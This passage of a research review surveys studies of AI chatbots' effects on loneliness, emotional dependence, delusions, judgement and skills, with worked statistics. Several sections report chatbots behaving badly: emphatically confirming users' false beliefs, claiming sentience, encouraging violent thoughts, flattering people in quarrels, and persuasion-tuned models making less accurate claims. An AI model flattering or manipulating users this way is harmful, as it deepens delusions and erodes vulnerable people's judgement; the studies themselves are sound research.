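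Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. About 8% of the written answers from the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people in this way, and 19% described seeking out more company. But 42% reported little or no change in social life, and 9% reported a change that was mixed or for the worse.

Giving up AI made no significant difference to people's mood or general well-being. The estimate for loneliness is imprecise, because Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size suited to detecting an effect of 0.3, three times as large as the one they found. Their p-value of 0.028 (the chance of a result at least this extreme if giving up AI made no difference) implies a plausible range from about 0.01, which is too small for anyone to notice, to 0.19.

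Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the fourteen-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were its less lonely members, giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results, though no adjustment can rule out every difference between people who stay and those who leave.

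When people gave up AI, loneliness fell more among those who had used ChatGPT for more years, but the time they had spent on it each day made no difference. Perhaps the effect builds up over years, as people get out of the habit of asking each other things. If so, a study of newer users would underestimate it. But the result also suggests that even long-standing users can regain the habit within two weeks, which counts against the idea that AI does permanent damage to social life. The evidence is weaker for people who are deeply attached to AI, because the study left out anyone who wouldn't give it up for $40 a week.

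### What an effect of 0.1 means

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If a loneliness questionnaire gives scores from 20 to 80, and about two-thirds of people score within 10 points of the average, the standard deviation is about 10 points. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is then about one point, which a person could produce by changing a single answer from "sometimes" to "rarely".

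The table below assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person from the group that gave up AI is less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group. If giving up AI had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Change on the 20-to-80 scale | Chance of being less lonely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (during the fortnight) | 1 point | 53% |
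| 0.16 (two weeks afterwards) | 1.6 points | 55% |
| 0.30 (what the study was designed to detect) | 3 points | 58% |
| 0.80 (what psychologists usually call "large") | 8 points | 71% |

An average can hide big differences between people. An effect of 0.1 could mean that everyone became one point less lonely, which would hardly matter to anybody. It could also mean that one person in ten became ten points less lonely, which would greatly improve their lives, while the other nine didn't change. The written answers suggest something in between, since about four in ten people described better social lives.

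Loneliness is bad for health. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites an analysis of 70 studies in which social isolation, loneliness and living alone each predicted a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death. Those figures compare people who are isolated or lonely with people who aren't, so they don't show whether a one-point change in loneliness affects lifespan at all.

### Chatbots compared with strangers, journals and videos

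Several experiments have tested chatbots as companions, and their results depend heavily on how long the experiment lasts and what the chatbot is compared with.

Short conversations with chatbots can relieve loneliness. In one of the experiments for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had participants rate their loneliness before and after talking for 15 minutes to either a companion called Jessie, a general AI assistant or a very limited chatbot. The researchers expected Jessie to help most, because it would make people feel heard. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

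*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), published by the University of British Columbia, describes a two-week experiment by the university's Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely. Each day, one group chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Another group texted a first-year student they didn't know, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

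On the 20-to-80 scale, a student who started at 45 and became 9% less lonely would drop by about 4 points. This drop can't be compared directly with the one-point difference between groups in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because it is a change from before to after.

Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, which fits De Freitas's results. A chatbot can apparently improve someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely after two weeks. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that talking to a person makes people less lonely partly because it gives them a chance to care for someone else, which a chatbot can't give them.

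The comparison with a fellow student was slightly unfair to Sam. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had met briefly beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student might also introduce you to other friends or turn up at the same lecture. Dunn adds that university students have many chances to meet people, so AI companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults. UBC stresses that the experiment doesn't show that chatbots make anyone lonelier.

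After the experiment, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue the conversations, ahead of those who had used Sam. This is weak evidence against the prediction that most people will come to prefer AI companionship, although Sam was a research chatbot and no business was trying to keep its users.

Other results are less reassuring. *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?* (Folk) reports four experiments in which a total of 1,201 people shared good news with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. Participants found a highly responsive chatbot more rewarding than a less responsive human. This may be the more realistic comparison, because outside the laboratory the alternative to a chatbot is often a tired spouse or a friend looking at a phone. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that sycophantic AI makes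 contact with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger trial, with 981 people over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes mixed findings. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and reliance, while other kinds of use seemed to bring short-term relief. But people chose how heavily to use the chatbot, and every group had one, so the trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people become heavy users.

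### Lonely people seek out chatbots

Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use an AI companion, and the companions have no effect on anyone. Then 100 of the 180 users are lonely (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). A survey would find that users were more than four times as likely to be lonely, even though the companions caused none of the difference.

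The companions could even be reducing loneliness. If they ended it for a fifth of their lonely users, 44% of users would still be lonely, and the survey would still make AI look harmful.

This problem affects *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), in which Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 adult users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. According to Stanford University (2026), intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks, especially if they came to the site mainly for company. People who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with the chatbot also tended to have lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being.

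The researchers suspect that confiding in a chatbot helps less because it can't confide in return and may respond badly to emotional subjects. That may be right, but people in trouble also have more to confide. A woman whose marriage is ending will probably tell a chatbot more than a woman whose marriage is fine, and she will be unhappier regardless of how it replies.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Following the same people helps separate cause from effect, because a cause has to come first. In each round, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, for example to get advice on life decisions or just to talk (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study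 finds*).

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one round tended to make more use of chatbots four months later. People who increased their chatbot use tended to feel more isolated in the next round. Isolation and chatbot use may therefore each increase the other.

However, the link from chatbot use to later isolation appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a later loss of connection. Perhaps chatbots affect how isolated people feel without making them lose friends, or perhaps the answers to one question are too erratic to rely on. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Also, someone whose life is getting steadily lonelier might use chatbots more in March and feel worse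 in July even if the chatbots had no effect.

*Living with AI Companions*, a follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, offers the most detailed evidence on displacement. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being, once the researchers controlled for initial well-being and chatbot use at follow-up. But at follow-up, each extra standard deviation of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation less of that time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.02, a fifth of the small effect that Zhao and colleagues found.

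Even that may not be an effect of AI. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. A man who had just moved to a city where he knew nobody could have reported little company, heavy chatbot use and low spirits, all because of the move. 63% of the original participants didn't return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this as far as they could.

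Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Reddit users' posts before and after they started using a companion, and matched them with similar people. After starting, users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed grief more openly. However, people often make a change like this at a bad time, and a bereavement could explain both the new companion and the sadder posts.

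### How often use becomes dependence

Heavy use of an AI companion counts as emotional dependence only if it harms the rest of a person's life. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by analysing 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding fictional role play. They found at least one sign of overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or leaving an important judgement to the AI, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%.

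Signs of overreliance were also sparse, appearing in under a tenth of users' messages. The gap between 63.2% and 10.5% suggests that counting these signs as harm would greatly overstate the problem. But a transcript can't show that a user has stopped answering a sister's calls unless the user mentions it. People who donate their conversations may also be less troubled than those who keep them private. Half of the chat histories that the researchers could date covered only a few hours, far too short to show dependence developing.

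People's reactions to losing an AI companion show their attachment more clearly. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Elon University surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and some said they preferred it to dealing with people and would be unhappy to lose it. Grief alone doesn't prove dependence, since people also grieve for pets and for jobs they were right to leave.

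Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users after a year and found that 108, about a quarter, had stopped using the chatbots. Those who had chatted most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue, and they later used the chatbots more for company and told them more about themselves. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use as at least partly companionship rose from 173 to 217. Attachment therefore seems to deepen for some people, including some who didn't come for company.

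### Young people's friendships

In the Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, a third had used AI as a companion, and Gault reports that around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most of those who had used AI as a companion must therefore have had such a friendship too. Even if everyone without one had used AI this way, they would make up only about a fifth of the companion users.

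People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains both. Young people with friends they knew only online were also more likely to use AI for company. Strong in-person friendships were linked to less frequent loneliness, but the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable link.

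Few respondents seemed enthusiastic about their AI friends. In most countries, they were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or a low one. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% of the Poles, and nobody has explained the gap. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of American teenagers had similar results. According to Digital Journal, two-thirds found conversations with AI less satisfying than conversations with people, and 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

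Many of the young people with no friends, in person or online, also lacked a trusted adult outside the family. The link remained substantial after the researchers controlled for country, age, gender and relationships with parents. A youth club leader or a good teacher might matter more to these children than any rule about chatbots.

These surveys are evidence against the idea that AI has already displaced friendship among young people. They can't rule out a slow decline, because each survey measures only one point in time. For example, the share with a strong in-person friendship is 93% this year, but it could have been 95% three years ago and be on its way to 85%.

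### Who gains and who loses

Researchers disagree about whether lonely people gain or lose the most from AI companions. Zhang and colleagues found the worst results among people with small social networks. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study in Guangzhou, China, links AI companionship to lower loneliness, especially among people with fewer human ties. A large study of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, likewise found the strongest link between AI companions and well-being among very lonely people.

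What people would otherwise be doing may explain some of the difference. An old man who can't leave his flat may gain an hour of conversation in place of silence, while a student who talks to a chatbot for an hour may miss dinner with the people down the corridor. That would also explain why the results with Sam at a university were disappointing. But among the older people in the Guangzhou study who used AI for company, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. All these findings are correlations, and the Guangzhou participants weren't a random sample, so the explanation remains a guess.

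*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that people who confided in AI valued constant availability, anonymity, freedom from judgement and not having to burden anyone. Someone who worries about being a burden might benefit from telling a chatbot things they would otherwise tell nobody, but they might also tell it things they would otherwise have told a friend, who then never learns that anything is wrong.

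AI companions may have helped a few people a great deal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what those people would have done without it, but any estimate of harm that left out such cases would be one-sided. The review also describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented AI companion had better well-being at the end than students without one. Comparing the app with no app is an easier test than the one Sam failed.

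### Years of use, childhood and whole communities

The longest of these studies followed people for about a year, and the experiments were much shorter. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatting with Replika every day for 21 days to playing daily word games. About half of the people in *Living with AI Companions* had already used Character.AI for more than a year when they joined the study, but nobody had measured their well-being or friendships before they started using it. The products also change quickly. Some of those users took the first survey in September 2024, when chatbots were much weaker than they are today.

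None of these studies followed children. The experiments and long-term surveys recruited adults, and Gallup's youngest respondents were 15. By that age, most people have had years of practice making friends. Stein worries about children who grow up with a machine as nanny and tutor and never get that practice. Researchers couldn't ethically assign children to such an upbringing, but they could follow a large group, starting before any of them had used a chatbot, and compare early users with late ones.

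The experiments also intervened with individuals rather than whole communities. When someone in Zhao and colleagues' experiment gave up ChatGPT, most of their friends presumably went on using it and may have been too busy with it to offer more company. *Living with AI Companions* notes that a person who withdraws from friends and family also deprives them of company, and a survey of users alone would miss that loss. If a whole street gave up chatbots together, people might gain much more than 0.1, or they might turn to television instead. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign whole schools or towns, which none of these experiments did.

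## What studies show about belief, judgement and skill

Researchers can measure loneliness by asking people about it, because people usually know when they are lonely. This works much less well for false beliefs and poor judgement, because people don't know when they hold a false belief and may feel more certain than before. Researchers have instead used records of conversations, hospital notes, and experiments that test what people decide or can do after using AI.

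### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Douglas and Duvenaud had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment, which is about whole societies.

This study calls an individual "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. AI models rated the risk that each conversation would push the user in one of these directions, from none to severe.

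| Kind of distortion | What the conversation could do | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Leave the user with false beliefs | Claude confirms that relatives and the police are plotting against the user |
| Value judgement | Put the AI's moral verdicts in place of the user's own | The user asks who is right in every quarrel and trusts only Claude's answer |
| Action | Hand over decisions that depend on the user's values | The user sends a partner messages that Claude wrote, word for word, and comes back for the next one |

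Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. This reflects who talks to Claude and doesn't mean that Claude harmed them.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of all use, so an app that people use only for personal conversations might have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

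Most often, the user raised a suspicion, Claude emphatically agreed, and the user built on that answer, so the false belief grew more elaborate as the conversation went on. Claude seldom invented the belief itself, but agreeing in this way is a very harmful form of sycophancy.

A conversation that could mislead someone may not do so. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to a doctor, who could do harm by controlling what the patient can take and much of what the patient knows, though most doctors don't abuse that power. The researchers therefore looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million) and of a distorted action in 0.018% (about 270). Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote "it wasn't me". Most of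 those who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

These figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message the next day has little reason to return to tell Claude. The classifiers also make mistakes, although more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human rater's.

### A rising trend, and users who approve

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of these with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

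The rise may not mean that Claude got worse. It roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it built up over several months. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it. The rate can also rise because other kinds of rated conversations become less common. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates those errors, the same 50 conversations become 8.3% of the total instead of 5%. A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the rise, because the rate also went up within those subjects.

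For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had visibly acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't really their own, probably because many of them already regretted it.

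That matters because developers train chatbots on human approval. The researchers tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses on 360 invented prompts, designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers chosen at random. This test suggests that training would neither encourage the problem much nor remove it.

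### From a rate to a number of people

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They can't tell how many people those conversations would involve, because they saw each one separately and didn't know which came from the same user.

The same number of severe conversations can do very different amounts of harm depending on how they are spread across users. Suppose a million people each have 20 conversations a week, and 0.076% of these, or 15,200, are severe. If they are scattered at random, about 15,100 people, or 1.5% of users, have at least one that week. If a small group has only severe conversations, 760 people account for all of them. After a year, the random scatter would have reached about 55% of users, usually only once each,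 while the small group would still number 760. One such conversation a year probably does little harm, but 20 a week could ruin someone's life.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for users as well as messages. The table lists these estimates and applies the rates for users to the 1.2 billion people who used OpenAI's products each week in September 2026.

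| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

For suicide, the share of messages also includes vaguer hints and thoughts without a plan. Adding up the last column would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. The yearly totals also can't be worked out from the weekly figures. The number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 840,000, if they were the same people every week, to almost 44 million, if they were different people every week.

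OpenAI warns that its system flags some people wrongly, as any test for a rare condition does. Suppose 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and the system catches 400 of them. If it wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the others, that adds about 300 false alarms. The reported rate would be 0.07%, but over 40% of the people flagged would show no signs of psychosis.

These rates can't show what chatbots cause, either. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so if ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 4 million of them would have it even if they had never used a chatbot. To find out how many became ill because of ChatGPT, researchers would need to know how many similar people became ill without it.

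The estimates are also more than a year old, and OpenAI seems not to have updated them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations and mentions that a court had combined several mental health lawsuits against the company, but it gives no new rates. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), the company released its first report on teenagers' use in October.

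### Delusions

A delusion is a fixed belief that contrary evidence doesn't change. Since 2025, newspapers have described people who developed delusions during weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot, often calling this "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature, points out that this isn't an established diagnosis, and that the reported cases can't show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot, all before the chatbot has had any effect.

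The conversations themselves can be alarming. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of love, from either side, tended to come before much longer conversations. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed in this way, so these figures describe what happens when things go badly wrong. They don't show how often it happens. (The same paper cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with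 being on a waiting list.)

Hospital records give a better idea of how common such cases are. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 about 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse. The chatbot had strengthened existing symptoms in 18 of them. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy patients.

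For 17 of the 28, this was a first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary things such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. They note that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. But about 57% of the study period also fell after that date, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible.

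Among nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, Danish researchers identified 38 patients whom chatbots appeared to have harmed, mostly in ways related to their existing illness, according to Neuroscience News. That is about 0.07%, five times the Tennessee figure, although the Danish count wasn't limited to psychosis. Both counts probably miss many cases, since doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots and the researchers could find only patients who had mentioned them. The Danish team acknowledged that some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway, PsyPost reports.

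### Whether newer models are safer

Research on chatbots becomes outdated quickly. According to Psychiatric News, every version of ChatGPT that psychiatrists tested gave some inappropriate responses to psychotic statements, but OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time they published the results.

OpenAI's own figures suggest rapid progress. In October 2025, the company reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult cases found a smaller improvement, of 39% to 52%. They disagreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable about a quarter of the time.

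*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) independently tested AI models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another AI model checked for 16 kinds of behaviour. The test then moved to the user's next message, keeping the original reply in the conversation rather than the tested model's.

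In the original conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, 86% of the chatbot's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure was 50%. It fell without any improvement in the model, because the researchers had deliberately picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the worst ones didn't recur. The fair baseline for newer models is therefore 50% rather than 86%.

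GPT-5.4 did much better on that comparison, at 16%. It also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant cases, compared with 25% for the original chatbots. OpenAI's models got worse before they got better, as the older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 32%, better than GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64%, worse than a smaller model from the same family. All these developers have since released newer models, which the test didn't cover.

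Long conversations remained a problem. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30% to 41%. People who depend on an AI companion have the longest conversations, so after months of confiding in it they may get worse answers than a tester who starts a new conversation.

### Flattery and people's judgement of themselves

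Experiments can show whether sycophancy changes the judgement of people who aren't ill. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured sycophancy in 11 AI models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

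The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, randomly giving each person either a sycophantic one or one that didn't endorse what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. Even so, they rated their chatbot's answers 9% better and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment before *Science* published the work in 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

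An effect of one point after a single conversation is large. But people reported these intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of flattery. If one chatbot tells people they were right and another makes them doubt it, the gap between the two groups combines both effects.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that part of what Cheng's group measured was the benefit of a candid chatbot.

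Ibrahim's group also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, during which most of them discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that you might be wrong, and it didn't make people rate themselves more highly against the average person. But it made them almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7), though they spent no less time with them.

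So three weeks of flattery changed where people would go for advice, but didn't make them generally more arrogant. If that change lasted, they would hear fewer objections from people who know them. The chatbots in this experiment also kept no memory of past conversations, whereas many commercial ones store information about their users, and Bhattacharjee's group found that stored profiles make inappropriate agreement more common. In a separate test, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Nearly half preferred something else, so a company could find plenty of customers for a more candid product.

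### Persuasion towards falsehood and truth

Chatbots can also be used to change beliefs deliberately. In a short update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) conclude from laboratory studies that AI systems are getting better at influencing what people believe and decide.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran some of the largest of these experiments, which *Science* published in 2025. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. Training a model specifically for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use certain strategies made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make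 their claims less accurate. A developer who optimises for persuasion could therefore make a model less truthful without intending to.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Roughly a quarter of the believers stopped believing. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and rated over 99% of them true.

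Before this, many psychologists had thought that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional needs and that evidence does little to change them. The chatbot's advantage was probably patience and detail, since few people have the patience and knowledge to answer every obscure claim about the moon landing. But the researchers had instructed it to argue. A user who takes the same theory to a companion app, hoping to hear that it is true, may have a very different conversation, as the Claude study suggests. Whether chatbots make a population better or worse informed depends largely on what developers train them to do and what users ask for.

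### Skills that people stop using

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that might turn into cancer. At four Polish clinics, doctors began using an AI system that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at these clinics before and after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

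That is 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 in whom doctors found a removable growth. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners might be affected more. However, the decline could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points, and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Doctors may have kept the AI for the patients who seemed most likely to need it, which would leave fewer growths to find in the others. Even if the decline is real, AI usually helps doctors find more growths while it is switched on, so the harm to patients would come when it is switched off or fails.

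In a randomised trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI. When they later took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, and they didn't realise that they had learned less.

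Another group used a version of the same model that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full answers. These students did 127% better during practice, and about as well as the students without AI in the exam. Since the model was the same, the damage came from how the chatbot was set up. GPT-4 is now old, but a more capable model would presumably give full answers at least as readily. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an experiment with a more recent design, people who asked an AI assistant for the solution to a problem still tended to get it.

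Losing a skill isn't always a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. By that standard, losing the ability to do long division probably isn't disempowering. The shop owner who has stopped reading her own contracts is a harder case, because reading them was also how she could tell whether the chatbot had made a mistake. The colonoscopy and mathematics studies each covered only a few months, so they can't show whether such skills come back with practice, or what happens to people who never learned them.

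## From effects on individuals to effects on a society

The effects researchers have measured so far are mostly small. People who gave up AI for two weeks became about 0.1 standard deviations less lonely than people who gave it up for a day, and three weeks of flattery from AI left people slightly less satisfied with their human company. But each argument for civilisation-scale harm depends on a whole society changing, by becoming too divided to survive a shock, losing its say over its own culture or settling into a much worse way of life. Anyone who uses the studies to support one of these arguments has to explain how such small effects could change a whole society.

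### How small effects can grow

Small effects on individuals can matter across a large population, because a slight shift in the average moves many people across an important threshold. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two leading critics of social media, make this argument in a chapter of *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026). On a common wellbeing questionnaire, the average score is about 51, the standard deviation is about 7, and a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people are below that threshold. In experiments, cutting down on social media raised wellbeing by about 0.22 standard deviations. If everyone's score rose by that much, only 5% would be below the threshold, a fall of about a third. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would cut the share to 6.3%, which is 1.3 million fewer people in a country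 of 100 million adults.

Those 1.3 million people may not feel much different. An effect of 0.1 is only 0.7 of a point on this scale, so someone who moves from 40.5 to 41.2 counts as having recovered. The calculation also assumes that everyone's score changes by the same amount. If the gains went mostly to people who were already well, hardly anyone would cross the line. Adding up small harms also doesn't explain how a society would stop working. If a million people became slightly lonelier, that would be a real loss, but they could still vote, staff hospitals and help their neighbours.

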